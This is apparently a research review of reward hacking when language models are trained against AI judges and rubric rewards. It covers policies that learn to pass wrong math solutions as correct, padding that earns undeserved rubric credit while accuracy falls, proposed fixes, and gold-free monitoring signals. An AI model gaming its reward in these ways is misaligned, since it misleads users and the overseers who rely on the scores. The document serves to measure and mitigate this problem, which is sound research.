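The fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps when a 0.5B policy trained against a 3B judge, and after about 90 steps when a 1.5B policy trained against a 7B judge. If the gap between policy and judge determined the speed, the first pairing should have taken at least as long as the second, because its gap is larger. Policies tended to fool their judge less completely when the judge was initially better at telling right solutions from wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69). But the 12 pairings reuse the same few judges and policies, which is too little data to rule out the gap as an explanation.

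Judges of similar size also differed widely. Late in training, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7B OLMo judge. All of them gave a one-word verdict without reasoning. Only one of the judges was smaller than the policy it graded, so the results may not extend to a policy more capable than its judge.

### When the gold score peaked

The table lists when the gold score was highest in these studies and, for comparison, in one of the rent-seeking runs. For the math runs, the gold score is greedy accuracy on held-out problems.

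| Run | Proxy judge | Highest gold score | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 8B, medical | GPT-4o mini with rubrics | Step 240 | Fell about 3 points |
| Yang and colleagues, 8B, science | GPT-4o mini with rubrics | Step 200 | Fell 21.5 points |
| Liu and colleagues, all three policies | Non-reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | Later with larger judges | Fell |
| Liu and colleagues, all three policies | Reasoning, 4B and 8B | Late in training | No fall |
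| Wang, 1.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Step 40, a gain of 3.7 points | Fell to 18 points below the start |
| Wang, 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Step 60, a gain of 3.4 points | Returned to the starting level |
| Rent-seeking paper, Qwen policy | Qwen reward model | Step 370 | Stayed flat |

The step numbers aren't comparable across studies because the math runs used three times the learning rate of the other two AI-judge studies, and the number of answers per step ranges from 64 to over 1,000. The gains in the math runs are also small enough to be due to chance, so those peaks may not be real.

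Comparisons within a study are more useful than comparisons between studies. The medical and science runs used the same policy, judges and recipe, and their gold scores peaked only about 40 steps, or two checkpoints, apart, but the fall was about seven times as large on science. The timing of the peak is therefore a poor guide to the size of the fall. The most consistent pattern across studies is that better proxy judges did less damage. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the peak in Liu and colleagues' runs, and larger judges within each family were harder to fool on math problems. Larger reward models similarly delayed the peak in Gao and colleagues' runs.

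Quality can also peak well after exploitation begins. In 33 of the 42 math runs, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 before the accuracy of sampled solutions peaked, so the policies were getting better at passing off wrong solutions as correct while measured accuracy was still rising.

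## Rubric rewards that raise completeness and lower correctness

A rubric reward can make answers more complete and less accurate in the same run. The policy can score higher without giving better answers, either because the proxy judge wrongly credits it with meeting criteria or because it meets the criteria but gets worse in ways that none of them cover. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two effects separately. Their runs are also the closest evidence on detail as a judge-favored feature, because most of their criteria require a particular fact, list or warning.

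Four training runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. Two runs used medical questions and two used science questions. In each pair, the proxy judge was GPT-4o mini in one run and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in the other, with all other training settings the same. The gold judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose grades match those of medical and science experts about as closely as experts usually match one another. The panel and the proxy judge graded the same answers on the same criteria, so any gap between their scores comes from how they applied the rubric.

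### Credit that the panel rejects

Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 held-out prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the proxy judge marks it as met at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 if not, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 if not. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria between steps 100 and 125 and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40 percent. Credit for a criterion that only two of the three judges reject counts as deserved, so the rate probably understates the proxy judge's errors. Yang and colleagues track a similar quantity, the overclaim fraction, which also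 includes credit from earlier checkpoints.

| Run | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o mini | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new credit GPT-4o mini gave was undeserved, and in science this was true from the first 25 steps. Larger policies did no better. For Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the undeserved share on medical prompts also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

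The rate can rise even if the policy exploits the judge no more often than before. Criteria that the policy truly meets tend to stay met, so they are new only once, and eventually few are left to gain. If 60 deserved and 40 undeserved credits are new at one checkpoint, and 20 deserved and 40 undeserved are new at a later one, the rate rises from 40 to 67 percent while the number of wrong credits stays at 40. Whether or not exploitation becomes more frequent, a growing share of what the reward newly reinforces is error.

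The panel's scores show when the real gains stopped. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini, the panel's score rose from 24.6 percent to 37.9 percent at step 350, then fell to 36.0 percent by step 450. In science, it rose from 30.2 percent to 35.7 percent by step 250 and ended at 35.3 percent. The proxy score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. But a signal that Mahmoud and colleagues compute from the policy's own probabilities peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

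Results on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, were similar. The medical policy trained against GPT-4o mini rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say this policy lost a quarter of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19 percent. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b reached 31.9 percent at step 350 and ended at 31.6. They ran each configuration only once, so the size of the decline under the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, is uncertain.

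### How judges come to give undeserved credit

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into three types of about equal size. The examples below illustrate the types using the burn question.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for cool water and a warning against ice. The answer mentions only the water. |
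| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why ice is harmful. The answer says to avoid ice but gives no reason. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for blisters as a reason to see a doctor. The answer discusses severe burns in general. |

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, in nearly the same proportions. Some of the similarity between medicine and science may come from the method, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave out the topic and describe only the logical structure of the mistake. All three types of mistake favor an answer that touches on many things over one that deals with a few properly. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a direct check for this kind of error, which is to remove the evidence a criterion requires and see whether the judge still gives credit.

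### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

With gpt-oss-120b as the proxy judge, wrong credits were much rarer, but the policy still got worse by another measure. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare the final medical policy with the starting model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when it judged without one. On 432 prompts, a majority picked a winner both times. By the paper's counts, the trained policy won 86 percent of these with the rubric, and the starting model won 82 percent without it. On 304 of them, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

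The rubric-free judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The last column shows the same comparison on HealthBench prompts.

| Dimension | Starting model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
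| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Each of the three judges found that completeness improved while correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality got worse. Training against the stronger proxy judge reduced the drop in overall score from 2.26 to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even the best of the four policies, the science policy trained against gpt-oss-120b, won only 37.6 percent of rubric-free comparisons with its starting model.

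This preference comes partly from the rubric-free judges' instructions, which were to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The correctness scale is also based on the number of errors: one or two wrong claims correspond to a 5, three or four to a 3, and five or more to a 1. An answer with 20 claims and one error would score about 5, and an answer with 60 claims and three errors about 3, although 5 percent of the claims in each are wrong.

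The rubric-free judges were much more evenly split on HealthBench prompts, preferring the starting model on 407 of 718 decided prompts, or 57 percent. The trained policy's answers were also shorter there, averaging 3,444 characters, compared with 5,778 on RubricHub prompts. The starting model's answers averaged about 2,100 characters on both.

### Criteria that reward including something

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics themselves cause the remaining damage. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should contain but hard to list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. The researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts by what each one checks. Presence-based criteria, which give credit for including something, made up 90.2 percent of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which give credit for avoiding errors or unwanted content,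 made up 8.6 percent, and the rest fit neither type.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by starting model | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
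| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Makes only correct statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five rows are presence-based. Overall, the policy met 42.5 percent of presence-based criteria after training, up from 27.6, and 49.6 percent of absence-based ones, down from 51.6. With these weights, meeting 10 percent more of the presence-based criteria adds 9 points to the reward, while violating 10 percent more of the absence-based ones subtracts less than 1 point.

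Safety disclaimers are the clearest example of how a detail can earn credit without improving the answer. After training, the policy included the required disclaimers more than twice as often, but the rubric-free judges rated its answers slightly less safe. Another result in the table fits this explanation less well. The policy met criteria that require correct statements slightly more often after training, although the rubric-free judges found its answers less accurate.

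### More claims at about the same error rate

If presence-based criteria encourage the policy to add material, answers that meet more of them should be longer and contain more claims. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts at eight checkpoints of the medical run. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the answers contained more claims in total and more incorrect ones.

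Like a feature–quality slope, these correlations have to be measured within each prompt, because hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors. The researchers do this with fixed effects. For prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, they subtract the prompt's average over all checkpoints:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

They do this for both variables and then correlate the differences. The length results use 500 prompts and the claim results use 200.

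| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | +0.525 | −0.005 |
| Total claims | +0.439 | +0.004 |
| Incorrect claims | +0.204 | −0.078 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.008 | −0.122 |

The bottom row is the most important for interpreting the fall in correctness. When the policy met more presence-based criteria, it made more claims and more incorrect ones, but the share that was incorrect hardly changed. The correlations on HealthBench followed the same pattern but were smaller, at +0.166 for total claims, +0.071 for incorrect claims and −0.013 for the error rate. The added claims were therefore about as reliable as the earlier ones. The correctness score would still fall on the scale that counts errors, and a reader who acts on one of the additional wrong claims is still worse off.

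Fixed effects do not remove the influence of training itself. Length and presence-based satisfaction both rise over the run, so they would correlate within a prompt even if neither affected the other. Subtracting each checkpoint's average as well, or comparing several answers from one checkpoint to the same prompt, would test the link more directly. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational and suggest experiments that reweight the criteria or add penalties. Two studies have since tried both.

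### More weight on what to avoid

The closest follow-up, *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used the same starting model, medical prompts and rubrics. Its proxy judge was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and GPT-5.4 compared each trained policy with the starting model, using Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free instructions.

| Reward | Share of rubric weight earned | Win rate against the starting model | Length (characters) |
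|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | — | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two generic criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| AI judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Rubric combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Raising the weight of the absence-based criteria hardly helped, though it should have if the imbalance between the two types of criteria were the whole problem. But doubling their weight would raise their share only from 8.6 to about 16 percent, and they can penalize only the faults that someone thought to list.

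The two generic criteria, which required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, did even less. One likely reason is that the proxy judge can't apply them well. Its direct verdicts on whether a sentence was necessary had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for its verdicts on factual correctness.

The successful reward, which Ryu and colleagues call FORK, penalizes each unnecessary sentence. A language model splits the answer into sentences, and the proxy judge matches them to the criteria they help meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which its matching sentences share equally, so each sentence receives less when a point is repeated. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward is the harmonic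 mean of precision and the ordinary rubric score.

Suppose a four-sentence answer to the burn question meets three of four equally weighted criteria, and three of its sentences are necessary and correct. The rubric score and precision are both 0.75, and so is the combined reward. The policy then adds one sentence with the missing advice on when to see a doctor and six sentences of filler. The rubric score rises to 1.0, but precision falls to 4/11, and the combined reward falls to 0.53.

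With this reward, the answers were less than half as long as under the standard rubric and scored higher on completeness (5.73 versus 5.34). Correctness was 4.81, close to the starting model's 4.90, whereas the standard rubric had lowered it to 3.77. At least by GPT-5.4's ratings, a policy can therefore learn to give more complete answers without losing much accuracy.

The result supports a broader version of Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, in which the reward fails because it doesn't penalize extra content. It doesn't show whether requiring necessity or requiring correctness had more effect, because the reward always combined them. GPT-5.4's instructions also favored short, accurate answers, which is close to what the new reward encourages. The win rate was even higher, at 84.8 percent, with a different set of instructions, but that test left out the policies trained on the standard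 rubric. Precision also depends on the rubric, so a useful sentence that no criterion covers can count as unnecessary.

The standard run was also an extreme case. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the policy answered, signed off as "Qwen", and then answered again at greater length, several times. Its answers averaged 9,195 characters, which was probably close to the 2,000-token limit. The policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run wrote much less and won more often.

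### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum rather than to missing criteria. Under a sum, a policy that gets the most important decision wrong can recover the points by adding easy items. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical prompts and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation cost only 0.9, so an answer could score higher after both edits.

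They then trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score the answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage uses the detailed criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The training reward used neither set. Each row for a trained model is an average over three seeds.

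| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
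| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Rewritten groups, one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness did not improve. Together with Ryu and colleagues' result, this is good evidence that reweighting an existing rubric does not fix the problem. Grouping the criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, with the wording of the criteria unchanged.

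That supports the argument about sums, but it doesn't rule out the rubric's content as a cause. Adding one criterion, which rewards answers for staying within scope and suiting the person asking, recovered almost as much as grouping did (8.2 points compared with 8.9). Combining it with the rewritten groups recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 points lost. The paper cautions that this criterion measures nearly the same things as the appropriateness test. It also carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, which may be why it helped more than the two generic criteria that Ryu and colleagues added to rubrics of around 30.

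The paper's claim that length isn't the cause is weaker. Halving the length limit shortened answers by 42 percent and left appropriateness almost unchanged, so the last 5,000 characters probably did little harm. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's. The only run that brought length close to its starting level also restored most of the lost appropriateness, although its coverage shows that it learned little.

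The harm also depends on the subject. In a separate test that used the same four general criteria for every subject, training against the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Rubric-free judges disagreed about science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model in about 90 percent of the pairs it decided.

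In medicine, appropriateness fell early in training. When the researchers repeated the weighted-sum runs and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and to 23.8 by step 300, so the added detail never visibly helped on that measure. By contrast, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy, trained against gpt-oss-120b, was still gaining on HealthBench's detailed criteria at step 350. The runs differ in policy and proxy judge, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* the same answers, graded by the same model, also finished training with higher coverage and lower appropriateness. Whether and when detail stopped tracking quality therefore depends on which set of physicians' criteria is used to measure quality.

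## How to locate the point where a feature stops tracking quality

A developer who has a run's saved checkpoints and a gold judge can estimate when a feature such as length stopped tracking quality. This requires measuring the slope between the feature and quality among each checkpoint's answers to the same prompt. Plotting average scores is less work but often gives the wrong point in training.

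### Estimating the slope at each checkpoint

1. Choose several hundred prompts that training doesn't use, and keep them the same for every checkpoint.
2. Have each checkpoint write several answers to each prompt, always with the same sampling settings.
3. Measure the feature in every answer. A program can count tokens, but counting details takes another language model.
4. Have the gold judge score every answer.
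5. Estimate the slope at each checkpoint from the differences among answers to the same prompt.
6. Compute an interval for each slope.
7. Average the slopes of neighboring checkpoints, and find the step from which the smoothed slope stays at or below zero.

For step 5, let $x_{ij}$ be the amount of the feature in answer $j$ to prompt $i$, $g_{ij}$ the answer's gold score, and $\bar x_i$ and $\bar g_i$ the averages for that prompt. The slope is

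$$b = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar x_i)(g_{ij}-\bar g_i)}{\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar x_i)^2}$$

Suppose a checkpoint writes three answers to the burn question and three to a harder question about tax law.

| Prompt | Lengths (hundreds of tokens) | Gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Burn | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Tax | 5, 6, 7 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.0 |

The formula gives a slope of about +0.17 per hundred tokens. A single line fitted to all six answers, without separating them by prompt, would have a slope of about −0.17, because the harder prompt gets longer and worse answers.

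To compute an interval for the slope, the developer draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all of a prompt's answers together, and recomputes the slope. After about 1,000 repetitions, the interval is the middle 95 percent of the slopes. Wang and colleagues computed their intervals this way in the rent-seeking paper. The same resampling gives an interval for the decoupling point if the developer repeats the smoothing and the search for the crossing each time. Some resamples may never cross zero, and their share is worth reporting. On artificial data with a known slope of 0.5, Wang and colleagues' estimator returned 0.51.

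The slope's standard error is roughly

$$\frac{s_e}{s_x\sqrt{n(k-1)}}$$

for $n$ prompts and $k$ answers per prompt. Here $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the feature among answers to one prompt, and $s_e$ is the standard deviation of the part of the gold score that the feature doesn't explain. Take 500 prompts, eight answers each, an $s_e$ of 0.5, and an $s_x$ of 0.3 in log length, which means that answers typically differ from their prompt's average by about 30 percent. The interval is then about ±0.055. The gold slopes in the rent-seeking runs were between −0.07 and +0.06, so one checkpoint would barely be enough to tell them from zero. Averaging five checkpoints narrows the interval to about ±0.025, if their errors are independent.

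This design would need 120,000 gold scores for thirty checkpoints. If the gold judge costs 20 times as much as the proxy judge, as it did for Yang and colleagues, those scores would cost about eight times as much as judging every training answer in a 600-step rent-seeking run. It is cheaper to score six widely spaced checkpoints first, find the two between which the slope changes sign, and then score only the checkpoints between them. This works if the slope changes sign only once.

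### Why the gold peak and the proxy–gold gap give other dates

The step where the gold score peaks is easier to find, but it depends on everything that changes during the run. In the earlier worked example, quality was $6L - L^2$ for an answer of $L$ hundred tokens, and the judge added 4 points per hundred tokens. In two hypothetical runs, D and E, answers grow by 100 tokens every 100 steps, and something unrelated to length also changes quality by 2 points every 100 steps. This second change raises quality in run D, perhaps because the policy follows instructions better, and lowers it in run E, perhaps because the policy invents more facts. The judge scores this second change correctly.

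| Step | Length (tokens) | Slope of quality on length | Gold score, run D | Gold score, run E | Proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | +4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 200 | +2 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 200 | 300 | 0 | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| 300 | 400 | −2 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 400 | 500 | −4 | 13 | −3 | 20 |

Length stops tracking quality at step 200 in both runs, but the gold score peaks at step 300 in run D and at step 100 in run E. The gap grows by 4 points every 100 steps both before and after step 200, so it doesn't show when this happened. The capture index, which compares the gold gain with the proxy gain, can't isolate length either.

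The Llama policies in the rent-seeking runs resemble run D. Their gold scores rose although the slope on length was negative.

Gold curves are also often flat near the top, which makes the peak hard to locate. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge, Mahmoud and colleagues report a panel score of 37.89 percent at step 250 and 37.92 percent at step 350. They give step 250 as the peak in one place, but their table has the higher score at step 350. A difference of 0.03 points is too small to tell which step is the peak.

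The gold peak is still better for choosing which checkpoint to release, because users get the whole answer, not just its length. The slope is more useful for deciding which feature the reward should stop encouraging.

### When the answers become more alike

Some developers may prefer to plot the correlation between the feature and the gold score, which has no units and always lies between −1 and 1. But the correlation depends on how much the answers vary. With slope $b$, it is

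$$r = \frac{b\,s_x}{\sqrt{b^2 s_x^2 + s_e^2}}$$

If the slope is 1 and $s_e$ is 1, the correlation is 0.89 when the feature's standard deviation is 2 and 0.45 when it is 0.5, even though one more unit of the feature adds one point of quality in both cases. This effect, called range restriction, is likely to occur during reinforcement learning because training often concentrates the policy on a narrower set of answers.

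The slope doesn't shrink in this way, but it becomes less precise. When the feature's spread falls from 2 to 0.5, the standard error is four times as large, and restoring the original precision takes 16 times as many answers. If every answer hits the token limit, length no longer varies and the slope can't be estimated. It therefore makes sense to plot the feature's spread next to the slope.

Errors in counting the feature do affect the slope. Token counts are exact, but a language model can miscount the details in an answer. If its count has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimated slope is 94 percent of the true one when the true counts have a standard deviation of 2, but only 50 percent when they have a standard deviation of 0.5. So if the true counts become less varied, a feature that matters as much as before would seem to be losing its value. Counting the details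 with two different models makes it possible to estimate the error and correct for it.

### When checkpoints are mixed

Pooling answers from different checkpoints can flip the sign of the slope. In this invented run, the policy writes two answers to the same prompt at each of three checkpoints.

| Step | Shorter answer | Longer answer | Slope per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 tokens, score 0.9 | 400 tokens, score 1.1 | +0.1 |
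| 300 | 400 tokens, score 0.6 | 600 tokens, score 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 500 | 600 tokens, score 0.3 | 800 tokens, score 0.5 | +0.1 |

At every checkpoint, the longer answer is better. Across checkpoints, the average length rises from 300 to 700 tokens while the average score falls from 1.0 to 0.4. A line through all six answers has a slope of −0.08 per hundred tokens, so a developer who relied on it would blame length for a decline that has some other cause. Adding a length penalty might then remove the one thing that was still helping.

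The opposite error can also occur when sampling sharpening raises gold scores early in a run while answers get longer, which makes the pooled slope positive even when length has no effect.

Mahmoud and colleagues subtract each prompt's average over the whole run, which corrects for differences in prompt difficulty. It doesn't solve the problem above, since all six answers in the table respond to the same prompt. Prompt difficulty had distorted their data when they first pooled all prompts and checkpoints, so that answers that met more of the rubric seemed to contain as many incorrect claims as other answers, or fewer. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the rubric contained more incorrect claims.

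The rent-seeking paper estimates its slopes by comparing answers within each prompt and step, which rules out a sign flip of this kind. But it pools the whole run, so a slope of +0.2 in the first half and −0.1 in the second would average to +0.05 if the answers varied equally in both halves.

### Repeated looks at a noisy curve

Dating the decoupling point to the first slope estimate at or below zero can give a false date, because each additional checkpoint is another chance for noise to produce such an estimate. Suppose the true slope is +0.05 at all 30 checkpoints and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. A single estimate then falls to zero or below about 5 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is 77 percent.

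Requiring three consecutive estimates at or below zero lowers the chance of a false date to about 0.3 percent. Averaging each estimate with its four nearest neighbors works about as well, but it makes the date less precise, because each average covers 80 steps when the checkpoints are 20 steps apart.

The highest point on a noisy gold curve is misleading because noise has usually pushed it up. In simulated runs with no real decline, Wang and colleagues found that subtracting the final gold score from the highest one gave an average loss of 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as large as the biggest loss in their real runs, 0.10. They therefore measured the gold score every 50 steps, averaged each point with its two neighbors, and compared the highest average with the mean of the last three points, which reduced the false loss to 0.02.

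If a developer tests many features and reports the one that crosses zero first, chance probably helped to choose it. Choosing the features, the smoothing and the crossing rule before looking at the scores prevents this. Wang and colleagues did so for their main analyses, but they added the length analysis after seeing how little of the gap their rewrites explained, and they label it exploratory.

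### Removing the feature, adding it and matching on length

Even a well-estimated slope is only a correlation, since a policy may write longer answers on subjects where it is more accurate. To test the feature's effect directly, one can rewrite each checkpoint's answers without the feature, have the gold judge score both versions, and average the difference. The feature still helps as long as removing it lowers the average gold score.

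The rewrites should change only the feature being tested, and this needs careful checking. Wang and colleagues inspected 110 rewrites by hand and tightened several rules that had removed too much. They then checked all 10,907 responses from which a rule had removed a closing summary and found that none had lost its answer. The disclaimer rule was less exact, since only 87 percent of the sentences it removed were disclaimers. They discarded a rule for text addressed to the grader because all 20 matches they read were legitimate content.

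Rules like these suit headings and closing summaries, but the eight rules barely changed the answers' length. Shortening an answer requires deciding which content to cut. A language model can do this, but it may also fix errors or improve the wording. One safeguard is to have the same model paraphrase each answer at its original length and measure how much the gold score changes. Shortening gives evidence about length only if it changes the score by more than paraphrasing does.

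Adding a feature and removing it are separate tests. Adding a closing summary may help a 700-token answer, while removing one from a 200-token answer does no harm. If the two tests give different results, the feature's value probably depends on the rest of the answer.

To tell padding from diminishing returns, it helps to compare the gold scores of answers to the same prompt from an early and a late checkpoint, using only answers that differ in length by less than 10 percent. If the late answers score lower, padding is the more likely cause.

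Matching answers on their gold score can reveal which features to test. Wang and colleagues did not match answers when they first tried to list what their proxies overrated, and ordinary differences in quality dominated the results.

Researchers can also change the training. The rent-seeking paper includes two runs of a Qwen policy against the Qwen proxy with a length penalty. Final answers averaged 152 tokens, compared with 420 without the penalty, and the policy's win rate against the SFT model fell from 66.6 to 60.4 percent, as measured by two AI judges from a model family not used in the training. The drop is consistent with the positive gold slope on length in that pairing (+0.06). But the penalty made answers much shorter than the SFT model's 224 tokens, so the result is better evidence about the effect of cutting length below its starting point than about whether the last 200 tokens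 were useful.

### What the published runs computed

None of the training studies covered so far estimates the feature–quality slope separately at each checkpoint. The rent-seeking paper comes closest.

| Study | Evidence on length or detail and gold scores |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, rent-seeking runs | One slope per pairing, within prompt and step, pooled over 600 steps |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Correlations within prompts but across eight checkpoints |
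| Wiliński and colleagues | Average length during training, gold comparisons of final policies |
| Yang and colleagues | Average gold score every 20 steps, no lengths by checkpoint |
| Gao and colleagues | Average gold score by distance from the starting policy |

The rent-seeking runs may already provide the data for a better analysis. They produced three answers per prompt at each scored step, and Wang and colleagues plan to release them all. That is too few to estimate the slope precisely at each step, but it might be enough to compare the first, middle and last thirds of a run.

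### Signals that need no gold judge

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap. It measures how differently the policy writes when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute the average log-probability per token of each answer twice, once with the rubric in the instructions ($\ell^{\text{cond}}$) and once with only the user's prompt ($\ell^{\text{prompt}}$):

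$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\big)$$

An answer with an average log-probability of −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it contributes −0.3 to the gap. The gap is normally negative, and its size estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

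In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score over training was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the turning points are better evidence. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge, the gap peaked mid-run and then leveled off or reversed. With gpt-oss-120b, it was still narrowing at the end.

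Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger policies. The gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the 7B policy (step 250) and the 14B policy (step 200), but for the 32B policy the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score. Stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percent below its maximum, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping at the proxy score's peak.

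The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse and came to resemble the ordinary ones. To check, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade the answers written with the rubric in the two runs with GPT-4o mini. These scored 75 to 83 percent in medicine and 65 to 69 percent in science throughout training, while the ordinary answers never exceeded 38 percent in medicine or 36 percent in science. Length growth doesn't explain the signal either, because answers grew more in the runs where the gap stalled (4.1-fold in medicine, compared with 2.8-fold under the stronger judge).

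The self-internalization gap takes much less compute to measure than the exploitation rate, which needs three frontier judges at every checkpoint. However, it only measures progress toward the rubric. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, it did not reveal a problem, although rubric-free judges preferred the starting model to the trained one. The gap can therefore help show when exploitation of a weak judge begins, but it would miss harm caused by what the rubric leaves out.

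A second kind of signal comes from unusual answers in a reward model's internal representation. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each answer into a vector and favors keeping only the information that predicts human preferences. Answers that GPT-4 labeled as overoptimized (because they were overly cautious, off-topic or repetitive) mostly lay far from the SFT model's answers in this vector space.

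The paper measures this with the cluster separation index. It groups the trained policy's answers into clusters, multiplies the number of answers in each cluster by the distance from the cluster's center to the nearest SFT answer, and sums the results. If 90 answers form a cluster at distance 0.2 and 10 form another at distance 5, the index is 18 + 50 = 68, so a few answers far from the SFT answers can account for most of it. Because the index is a sum, comparing checkpoints requires the same number of answers from each.

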